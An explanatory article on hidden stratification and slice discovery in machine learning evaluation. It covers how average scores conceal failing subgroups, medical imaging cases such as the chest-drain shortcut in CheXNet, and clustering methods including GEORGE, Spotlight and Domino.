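# Finding model failures in subgroups that evaluation data does not label

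## Why an average score can hide a failing group

A machine learning model can do well on average and still fail often on one group of people or one kind of input. Developers usually look for such gaps by comparing scores between groups, which works if each test example is labeled with its group. Often these labels are missing because they were expensive to collect or because nobody suspected that the distinction mattered. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Computer scientists call the use of algorithms to search for the failing groups "slice discovery". The problem also occurs in face classifiers, speech recognition and language models.

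### Items, slices and subgroups

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes how systems are evaluated in most areas of AI. Evaluators run a system on many test items, each made up of an input and a correct answer or some other rule for judging the output. They score each output, for example 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one, and then reduce the scores to one or a few averages. The failure rate is the share of items on which the model's output counts as wrong or harmful. A model that misreads 48 out of 1,000 X-rays has an overall failure rate of 4.8%.

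Many tests also come with metadata, which are properties recorded for each item besides the input and the correct answer, such as the patient's age, the hospital, or the language or difficulty of a question. A slice is a set of test items that share some property, whether or not the metadata include it. A subgroup is the corresponding group in the world. For example, if a test contains forty X-rays of a rare fracture, those X-rays are a slice, and the people who have that fracture are the subgroup. Prevalence is the share of test items that belong to the slice, or the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup.

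Evaluators measure slices but mostly want to know about the subgroups those slices are drawn from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardised tests) for language models and treated the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items. So a slice can misrepresent its subgroup by chance or because of how people chose the items.

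### The arithmetic of an average

Divide a test into groups that do not overlap and together cover every item. The overall failure rate is then the sum, over the groups, of prevalence times failure rate:

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

Here p is a group's prevalence, f is its failure rate, and the prevalences add up to 1. This identity involves no statistical assumption, because each product is the group's number of failures divided by the number of items in the whole test.

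Suppose that 40 of 1,000 items belong to a group that nobody has marked.

| | Items | Prevalence | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked group | 40 | 4% | 24 | 60% |
| All other items | 960 | 96% | 24 | 2.5% |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 100% | 48 | 4.8% |

A second model that fails evenly, at 4.8% on every kind of item, gets exactly the same score. Someone who has only the total is looking at one equation with two unknowns. The unmarked group could have a failure rate of zero, with the rest at 5%, or a failure rate of 100%, with the rest at about 0.8%, and F would still be 4.8%. (The total does start to put a ceiling on the hidden failure rate once the group's prevalence exceeds F, which at 4% this group's does not.)

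Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give a starker hypothetical case, in which a system is right on all 90 items from one group and wrong on all 10 from another, for an accuracy of 90%. Burnell and colleagues cite a real classifier that sorted faces into male and female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

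The weights in the sum come from the test, so they may not match each group's share of cases where people use the model. If the unmarked group made up 20% of real cases instead of 4%, the model in the table would fail 14% of the time, even though its failure rate on each group stayed the same. Burnell and colleagues describe the reverse effect, in which testing only on light-skinned faces would sharply raise the face classifier's accuracy without making it any better at classifying faces.

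Average scores can also mislead when comparing versions of a model. An update could halve the failures among the 960 ordinary items, from 24 to 12, while raising those in the unmarked group from 24 to 32. The overall failure rate would drop from 4.8% to 4.4%, so the update would look like an improvement even though the model would now fail on 80% of the unmarked group.

The identity holds for any score averaged over items, not just for right-or-wrong scoring. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) examines a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It measures log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true answer. The average loss over 30,000 people was 0.35, with 0.41 for the 20,000 men and 0.22 for the 10,000 women. People with doctorates had a higher loss, 0.56, but there were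 only about 400 of them. Bringing their loss down to the average would have lowered the overall loss by roughly 0.003, which few people would notice on a results page.

### Three reasons why nobody sees the gap

In the simplest case, the metadata include the relevant attribute but nobody has used it. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which Barocas and colleagues define as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. It needs no new method. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires clinical trial results to be broken down by race, gender and age.

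Even so, evaluations often leave out scores by subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of studies of radiology products on the market, counted 453 studies in which comparing the sexes made sense. Of these, 366 recorded the patients' sex, but only 59 of those 366 gave the product's performance by sex. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to include a subgroup analysis. Language model benchmarks look better. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 322 papers described metadata for their items and 363 gave separate scores for some part of the task. But a split by difficulty, for example, reveals little about how a model handles questions that assume knowledge of a particular culture. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a system that labels existing benchmark items by subject, required skill, format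 and cultural specificity, among other things. The labels revealed structured differences in model performance that the aggregate scores had entirely obscured.

Outsiders can do this kind of work only if they have the result for every item. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run produces item-level data and that evaluators routinely discard them after computing the aggregate. The paper's public archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

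Even with good metadata, evaluators must choose which breakdowns to compute. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women, in a population split evenly by race and gender. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, so the classifier looks fair on either attribute alone, even though no black woman ever gets one. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 combinations, far more than most tests have items.

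A suspected failure is harder to check when the test data do not record the attribute that defines the group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who notices that a filter for toxic comments has flagged a few harmless ones that mention Muslims. The developer suspects a pattern, but the test data have no field for "relates to Muslims". The developer could use a proxy, an observed signal that stands in for the missing attribute. A search for "muslim" and "islam" is a crude proxy, and it misses comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or Turkey instead. Yang and colleagues have a language model read each comment and decide whether it relates to Muslims, which catches more. But people can disagree about whether a remark about Turkish politics relates to Muslims, and every wrong guess puts a comment in the wrong group and distorts the measured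 failure rate.

People tend to divide evaluation data by whatever criteria are easiest to apply. Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 criteria in use. Almost all, such as a text's domain, its length or the number of answer choices, came from existing annotations or a few lines of code. Only one, topic, relied on machine learning.

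If nobody has thought of an attribute, evaluators can't break results down by it or use a proxy to estimate it. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) notes that an image model might do badly on a particular age group, pose, background or lighting condition, and that it is extremely difficult to anticipate every such possibility. For a chest X-ray model, few people would have started their list with whether the patient already had a chest drain, but this turned out to matter a great deal for detecting collapsed lungs. Evaluators can look for such failures with a slice discovery method, an algorithm that searches evaluation results for slices with a high failure rate without needing slice labels.

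An attribute can move from one situation to another. Once a discovery method finds a candidate and a person names it, the attribute is known but unrecorded. Evaluators can then guess it by proxy or pay people to label it, and once they have labels, they only need to break down the results by group. The evidence gets firmer at each step. A newly discovered slice is only a hypothesis that some failing group exists, a failure rate computed from a proxy is an estimate that includes the proxy's mistakes, and a failure rate computed from accurate labels comes from counting the group's failures directly.

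### Why a pile of errors is not yet a slice

An evaluator who knows which items the model got wrong still can't find a failing group just by searching for the set with the highest failure rate. On any test with at least one failure, the set of all failed items has a failure rate of 100%, which no other set can exceed. In the worked example, this set contains 48 items. The model that fails evenly at 4.8% has a set just like it, so finding one is no evidence that a failing group exists. The set also can't be used to predict failures on new cases, because nobody can tell whether an X-ray belongs to it before knowing whether the model misread it. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about fairness. If critics may define a group after the fact, they can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues call this overfitting, the usual term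 for a rule that fits the data at hand so closely that it captures nothing general.

Reading a model's worst errors also tends to be unhelpful. d'Eon and colleagues looked at the examples with the highest loss for several models. For a model that predicts gender from faces, these included covered faces, bad lighting, blur and people partly out of the frame. For a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, they were almost all mislabelled reviews, such as a complaint that a CD was a waste of money, attached to a rating of four or five stars. The model had classified many of these reviews correctly, but the loss was high because the labels were wrong.

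A patient reader might still notice a feature that many failures share, but they also need to know how common it is among all the items. Suppose 30 of the 48 failures are outdoor photographs. If 625 of the 1,000 items are outdoor photographs, the failure rate outdoors is 4.8%, the same as everywhere else. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) apply this check to hypotheses, which are people's descriptions of groups on which the model does badly. A hypothesis counts as correct only if accuracy over all the images that match it, including those the model got right, is lower than accuracy on the wider class by more than a set threshold. For the unmarked group in the table, that means counting the 16 successes along with the 24 failures.

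A slice needs a definition that someone can apply without knowing where the model went wrong. For tabular data, Chung and colleagues use conditions on recorded features, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". For text and images, the definition can be a description in words or a region of an embedding space, in which a list of numbers represents each input and inputs that are similar in some respect lie close together. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) let the function that decides whether an item belongs to a slice use the input and the correct answer, but not the model's output. This rule allows "X-rays of broken hips" as a slice but excludes "broken hips that the model missed".

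The search itself uses the errors to choose among the available definitions. It could therefore choose a definition that picks out exactly the failures without referring to errors, such as a list of 48 file numbers or a region contorted enough to wrap around every failed item. Kearns and colleagues prevent this by restricting the groups in advance to those that a limited, structured family of rules can define. They require the family to have bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly its rules can divide a set of data points. Given that limit and a large enough dataset, the rates measured in the sample will be close to the true rates for every group in the family at once.

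These restrictions make the task reasonably well defined. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it as finding a slice that is as coherent as possible and whose average loss exceeds that of the whole population by more than a threshold. A slice is coherent to the degree that its members share one property that a person can recognise and name. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the items outside it rather than with the whole population, which makes little difference when the slice is small. In the worked example, the gap is 57.5 percentage points by their measure and 55.2 when the slice is compared with the whole population.

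The analyst decides how large the gap must be and how small a slice is still worth reporting. Chung and colleagues prefer large slices, partly because measurements on small ones are noisy and partly because small ones have little effect on the model's overall performance. Noise is a real problem, but the second reason is harder to accept where safety is at stake, because it means ranking groups by their effect on the same average that hid them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that in medicine serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so the slices that barely affect the average may well contain the patients whom the model's errors would harm most.

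## Hidden stratification: what the medical imaging studies found

In medical imaging, one label often covers several visibly different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes tumours both in the centre of the lung and near its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for hidden stratification between such unlabelled subclasses in three collections of X-rays. They labelled subclasses in advance, reviewed a model's errors by eye, and tried clustering. The full version of their paper, published in 2020, repeats the 2019 medical results and adds experiments on everyday photographs.

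The results use two main measures, sensitivity and AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, so the failure rate among those patients is one minus the sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on the threshold, the score above which the model counts an X-ray as positive. AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray showing the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

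| Task | Measure | Whole class | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | Cervical 0.911, subtle 0.900 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware 0.98, degenerative joint disease 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With chest drain 0.94, without 0.77 |

### Labelling subclasses in advance

The most direct method is to decide beforehand which subclasses matter and have an expert label them in the test data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, where the schema is the list of possible labels. They suggest a professional body could agree on such a list, so developers would know which results to report.

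They first tried this on a model with an AUC of 0.994 that finds hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and by appearance. The model missed 1.9% of all fractures, but 8.9% of cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 10% of subtle ones. These subgroups are small, and the model missed about seven of 81 cervical fractures and four of 38 subtle ones. Both differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, but according to the 2020 version, the differences in AUC were not. Much of the gap therefore depends on the threshold. At a threshold low enough to flag half of the unbroken hips, the model would catch nearly all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones.

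The second dataset, MURA, contains limb X-rays that radiologists marked only as "normal" or "abnormal" during their work. The abnormal X-rays include fractures, metal implants and degenerative joint disease. The model was almost perfect on metal implants and much weaker on degenerative disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this particular gap matters to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

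Schema completion misses any subclass that the schema's author doesn't think of. It is also expensive, and a new treatment or disease can make the list of subclasses out of date. Labels can also go unused. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a well-known skin cancer study whose dataset had labels for more than 2,000 diagnostic subclasses, but whose published results covered only the top-level categories.

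### Reviewing errors by eye: the chest-drain case

In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a copy of CheXNet, a widely studied chest X-ray model. Its developers trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The conditions it detects include pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall.

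A radiologist examined the model's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. If an X-ray shows a drain, somebody has usually already found and treated the collapsed lung, so detecting it again does little for the patient, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

The radiologist then labelled the whole test set for drains. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold that flags half of the patients who don't have a pneumothorax, the model would find 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% for those without. Part of this last difference would probably appear with any model, since a pneumothorax is much more likely in a patient who has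 a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, which doesn't fit well with their other figures. If they compared both subclasses with the same X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two subclass AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each. With drains in 80% of cases, that average would be about 0.91, but they report 0.87. A share of around 60% would fit better. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count drains in 63% of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set, though they used other people's drain labels and may not have used the same images. The discrepancy makes it unclear how common untreated cases were, but it doesn't change the gap between the AUCs of 0.94 for cases with a drain and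 0.77 for those without.

Error auditing can find subclasses that nobody would have listed, and it takes less work than labelling everything. But it relies on the auditor recognising a pattern in the errors. A radiologist can easily see a tube, but might miss a rare subclass that contributes only two or three errors, even if the model fails on most of its members.

### Clustering

The third method has an algorithm propose the subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which divides points into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. Their procedure was as follows:

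1. Take all the test images in one class, such as pneumothorax, and record the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final output.
2. Run k-means on these lists with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each k, consider only clusters of more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. From the resulting pairs, return the one whose centres are farthest apart.

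A person can then compare the high-error cluster with the low-error cluster. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so an auditor comparing them would have had a good chance of noticing the drains.

The method found nothing useful on MURA. Metal hardware made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease made up 12% and 8%. Degenerative disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases and had by far the lowest AUC, but neither cluster contained much of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could recognise this failure only because they already had the subclass labels. A user without those labels would have seen two clusters with different error rates and no obvious theme.

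Clustering can find a subgroup only if the features it uses distinguish that subgroup from other images. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that this is a serious limit when the features come from the model being evaluated. Training encourages a network to ignore details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as image noise, so its internal representation may suppress the irregularities that cause errors. They instead clustered chest X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each image contained. AUC varied more between these clusters, sometimes nearly twice as much, than between random groups with the same sizes and shares of positive cases. Later algorithms mostly use representations from a separate model, and many also use the evaluated model's errors to form the clusters.

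### Four proposed causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose that models do worse on a subclass that is rare, poorly labeled, visually subtle, or lacking a spurious cue (a feature that correlates with the correct answer but isn't part of the condition).

The researchers' medical example of a rare subclass is cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the hip fractures. The stronger evidence on rarity comes from CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. The researchers trained a network on the broad class labels only, and some subclasses scored more than 30 percentage points below their class. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variation between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of it was not due to chance. They then removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy fell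 from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole. For mountains, accuracy fell by 19 points on the subclass and 5 points on its class.

Poor labels are the proposed explanation for the model's failures on degenerative disease in MURA. A radiologist's review found that the original labels marked only 60% of images with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. In CIFAR-100, giving wrong labels to a quarter of the training images in a subclass lowered accuracy by 5 points for dolphins and 17 for mountains. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, adds that random labelling errors do relatively little harm to neural networks, while errors that depend on the class or image content do more. Medical labels have many of these more harmful errors because radiologists often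 leave out findings they consider unimportant.

The subtle hip fractures are the clearest example of features that are hard to see, while metal implants are easy to see because they show up bright white on an X-ray. Metal had the highest AUC in MURA even though it was the rarest of the three subclasses and its labels were less accurate than those for fractures. Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict failure. In the hip data, too, fractures just below the hip joint region made up 5% of cases and were rarer than cervical fractures, but the model found a larger share of them (95.7%).

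The chest drain is the spurious cue. The model could score well on treated patients by recognising the drain, but relying on this cue was less helpful, or even misleading, when there was no drain.

The medical results are consistent with all four causes, but the causes overlap in the data, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The subtle fractures were also rare, at 6% of cases. Degenerative disease had both poor labels and faint features. Patients without drains were a minority, and radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces. Only the CIFAR-100 experiments changed one factor at a time, and they covered just rarity and label errors.

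### Later tests of the chest-drain effect

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested another public copy of CheXNet at a hospital in Munich, using 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,476 of whom had a pneumothorax. They first compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the air gap, and the model did no better than chance for the largest gaps. In the reverse comparison, where only the patients with a pneumothorax had tubes, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. The first comparison is harsher than the one in the original study, because a model that relies on tubes gets both groups wrong.

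The same researchers also tested the model on 563 emergency X-rays without any tubes, which are closer to the cases where a hospital would want diagnostic help. The model's AUC was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the combined readings of trainee radiologists and 0.837 for trainee doctors from other specialties. Differences between the hospitals may explain some of the drop from CheXNet's published 0.889, but the result is consistent with the drain finding.

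Newer kinds of model show the effect as well. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from X-rays paired with text and can look for a condition by comparing an image with a short phrase. Five did better when the pneumothorax cases had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure suited to rare conditions. (The abstract says all six, but the results exclude CXR-CLIP, which was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another dataset.)

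Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of one of these models, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks, because they also sorted the X-rays without a pneumothorax by whether there was a drain. If they calculated the AUC within each group, every image in the drain group had a drain, with or without a pneumothorax, so the drain could not help the model pick out the positive cases.

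The drain labels are also doubtful. ChestX-ray14 still has no drain labels of its own, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes training a separate detector to supply them. Pedersen and colleagues used human labels for the pneumothorax cases and automatic ones for the rest. By these labels, 46% of the test patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 13% in Munich. They looked at five images themselves and found a visible drain in three that were labelled "no drain".

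Drains can also make a performance gap look as if it were caused by another attribute, such as sex. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared the sexes again after balancing the data so that drains were equally represented, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test may have been too small to detect a remaining gap, but drains seem to account for much of the original one. An audit by sex alone would have found a real difference but probably led to the wrong remedy.

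The effect doesn't always appear. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial product at a Tokyo hospital, using CT scans to establish the correct answers. Chest tubes were present in 45% of the cases the software detected and 42% of those it missed. With only 38 missed cases, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, but not one as strong as in Munich. The software was much worse at finding small pneumothoraces, detecting 44.9% of them compared with 97.4% of large ones. Doctors can often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so most of the hidden failures here were in less dangerous cases.

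### New cases and reporting since 2025

Breast imaging provides another example of subtle features. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, published in April 2025, examined a model that classifies patches of mammograms. The model was more likely to miss abnormalities that involved architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without an obvious lump. This held after the analysis accounted for breast density, race and age.

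*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a dataset with unusually rich metadata. The model's sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across 17 groups defined by the metadata, and from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 groups found by clustering. The group with the lowest sensitivity contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index. But the comparison makes clustering look better than it is, because the algorithm grouped images partly by the model's own predictions. In the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, the model labelled almost every image "enlarged", including 98% of the normal hearts. Grouping images that the model scored highly will produce a result like that whether or not the patients have anything else in common. A more useful lead was a group where the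 model performed poorly and many patients had pacemakers, which the metadata had not recorded.

Guidance on reporting has changed since 2020. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, published in 2022, cites hidden stratification as a reason to evaluate relevant subsets separately. Bissoto and colleagues list several newer guidelines that call for detailed subgroup analysis or checks for bias, including TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models.

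Published results have changed much less, as the review of radiology products in the previous section found. Bissoto and colleagues cite another review, which found reporting on age subgroups for fewer than 19% of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%. In January 2026, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, was still urging researchers to routinely report sensitivity and specificity by subgroup. Hospitals may also lack the necessary records. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that patient demographics, scanner details and image quality ratings are often missing where doctors use these models.

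Some studies now report detailed subgroup results. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in March 2026, covers 45,602 women and breaks down the results by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density, X-ray manufacturer, and cancer type, grade and size. It found no notable differences between the AI and human arms across the subgroups. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. The Siemens subgroup had only 35, so a single missed cancer would change its sensitivity by almost three percentage points.

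## Finding slices by clustering inputs and errors

Clustering by k-means helped to reveal the chest drains but found nothing useful in the limb X-rays. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published several slice discovery methods that look harder for small groups or make more use of the errors. Four of these, GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot, broadly follow the same steps:

1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each item into an embedding, usually several hundred numbers long.
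2. **Reduce (optional).** Another algorithm compresses each list to fewer numbers while trying to keep similar items close together.
3. **Group.** The method picks out sets of nearby items, in most cases taking the model's errors into account.
4. **Rank.** The groups with the worst errors go to the top of the list.
5. **Name.** A person looks through the top groups and tries to say what their members have in common.

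| Method | Source of the embedding | Reduced to | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The evaluated model | 1 or 2 numbers | Mainly after clustering |
| Spotlight | The evaluated model | Not reduced | A region moves towards high loss |
| Domino | A separate model of images and text | 128 numbers, if the list is long | Clusters include labels and predictions |
| PlaneSpot | The evaluated model | 2 numbers | Model confidence becomes a third number |

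### GEORGE: too many clusters on purpose

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) describe GEORGE, a method they first published in 2020. GEORGE starts with a model trained to distinguish broad classes, such as benign and malignant skin lesions, and takes the numbers the network computes just before its output for each example. It then uses these numbers to cluster the examples within each class, so that the clusters can correspond to subclasses.

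Standard clustering often missed small clusters, even when they were well separated from the rest. This is a serious problem because the small clusters are often the rare subclasses on which the model fails. GEORGE therefore makes more clusters than it needs and filters them:

1. Divide each class into k clusters, for every k from 2 to 10. Keep the version with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to any other.
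2. Split each of these clusters into five pieces.
3. Keep a piece as a new cluster if it has more than a minimum number of items and a better silhouette score than the same items had before the split. Otherwise, return its items to the original cluster.

The filter matters because too many clusters can be as harmful as too few. GEORGE's second stage trains a new model to do well on its worst cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a fixed number of clusters per class, the new model's accuracy on its worst digit was 95.0% with two clusters, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with 100.

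In the skin lesion data, about half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.922 when benign images with a patch were excluded. GEORGE separated the benign images with a patch from those without one almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, it also divided the images without a patch into two groups that the researchers had not defined in advance. In one of these groups, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. For benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, the AUC was only 0.875.

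A cluster that only partly matches a failing subclass will understate the problem. In a test on bird photographs, a model was right 97.3% of the time overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst real subclass. The low accuracy on the worst cluster was a useful warning, but the cluster also contained many birds the model classified correctly.

### Spotlight: a region that moves towards high loss

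GEORGE clusters each class separately, so it can't find a failure that spans several classes. It also divides all the data, including the parts where the model does well. The Spotlight method of d'Eon and colleagues searches only for regions of high loss and ignores class boundaries.

A spotlight is a round region of the embedding space with a centre μ and a precision τ. Higher precision makes the region narrower. An item with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

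kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

so the weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on item i, the algorithm chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss

Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S.

Without the minimum size S, the region could shrink around the single item with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest spotlights contained too few items to show a common theme, and the largest were too broad. They chose 2% for images and 5% for other data.

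The search begins with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. To find another spotlight, the algorithm multiplies each item's loss by 1 − kᵢ/k_max, where kᵢ is the item's weight in the first spotlight and k_max is the largest such weight, and searches again. This reduces the loss to zero for an item at the centre of the first spotlight and leaves it unchanged for an item outside.

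On a model that predicts gender from faces, the first three spotlights contained mainly faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. Two more picked out Asian faces and Black faces in poor light, although the algorithm had no labels for age or race. GEORGE's clusters on the same data mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions.

For a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, the researchers couldn't see a pattern by reading the reviews in each spotlight, so they looked for words that were unusually common there. For the first spotlight these included "que", "como" and "las", which showed that it had picked out reviews in Spanish. The model had learned only from English sentences and consistently classified the Spanish ones as negative. Results on chest X-rays were less impressive. Two spotlights had recognisable themes, a letter "R" at the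 side of the image and very high contrast, but both themes were also easy to spot among the images with the highest loss.

### Domino: clustering labels and predictions too

When a classifier looks for cars, a missed car and a false alarm can have the same loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell these mistakes apart. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to separate them by using both the correct label and the model's prediction, each as its own variable. They found that appending the loss to the embedding often failed, probably because one extra number has little influence among hundreds.

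Domino uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if each item came from one of several clusters. Each cluster has a share of the items, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a probability for each correct label and a probability for each prediction. Domino adjusts all of these to maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the clusters account for the data:

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

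The outer sum runs over items and the inner sum over clusters. P(Sⱼ) is the share of items in cluster j, zᵢ is item i's embedding, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each item is to belong to each cluster and updating the clusters to fit those estimates. At the start, almost all items in each cluster have the same label and the same prediction, such as cars that the model missed.

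The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions matter compared with the embedding. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and Domino groups items only by how similar their embeddings are. Setting γ to 10, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did, is like counting each label and prediction ten times. This is less extreme than it looks, because an embedding of 128 numbers contributes 128 terms to an item's log-likelihood within a cluster, while the label and prediction contribute one each.

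A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a test has 100 photographs of cars, of which 80 show the outside of a car and 20 the inside. The model misses 8 of the exteriors and 16 of the interiors. The embedding is a single number, centred on 0 for exteriors and 4 for interiors, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Within each kind of photograph, the errors have nothing to do with this number. All the photographs have the same correct label, so only the embedding and the prediction can affect the clusters. Here are two ways of making two clusters:

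| | First cluster | Second cluster | Failure rate in second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| By appearance | 80 exteriors, 8 of them missed | 20 interiors, 16 of them missed | 80% |
| By outcome | 76 detected cars | 24 missed cars: 16 interiors and 8 exteriors | 100% |

If each photograph belongs fully to one cluster, the log-likelihood of grouping by appearance minus that of grouping by outcome is about 45.6 − 36.0γ. The first term is positive mainly because the appearance clusters are more compact. The second is negative because all the photographs in an outcome cluster have the same prediction. Grouping by appearance therefore has the higher likelihood only when γ is below about 1.3. The higher γ gives a cluster with a higher failure rate but less coherence, since a third of its members are now exteriors.

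Using more clusters can make them coherent again. With four clusters and a high γ, the best grouping separates missed interiors, missed exteriors, detected interiors and detected exteriors. Domino fits 25 clusters, many of which contain mostly correct predictions. It then ranks them by how far the mix of predictions differs from the mix of correct labels. This ranking can miss errors that offset each other. If half the items in a cluster were cars and the model got every item wrong, half the predictions would still be "car", and the cluster would score zero. Starting with clusters that each contain one type of error makes this less likely.

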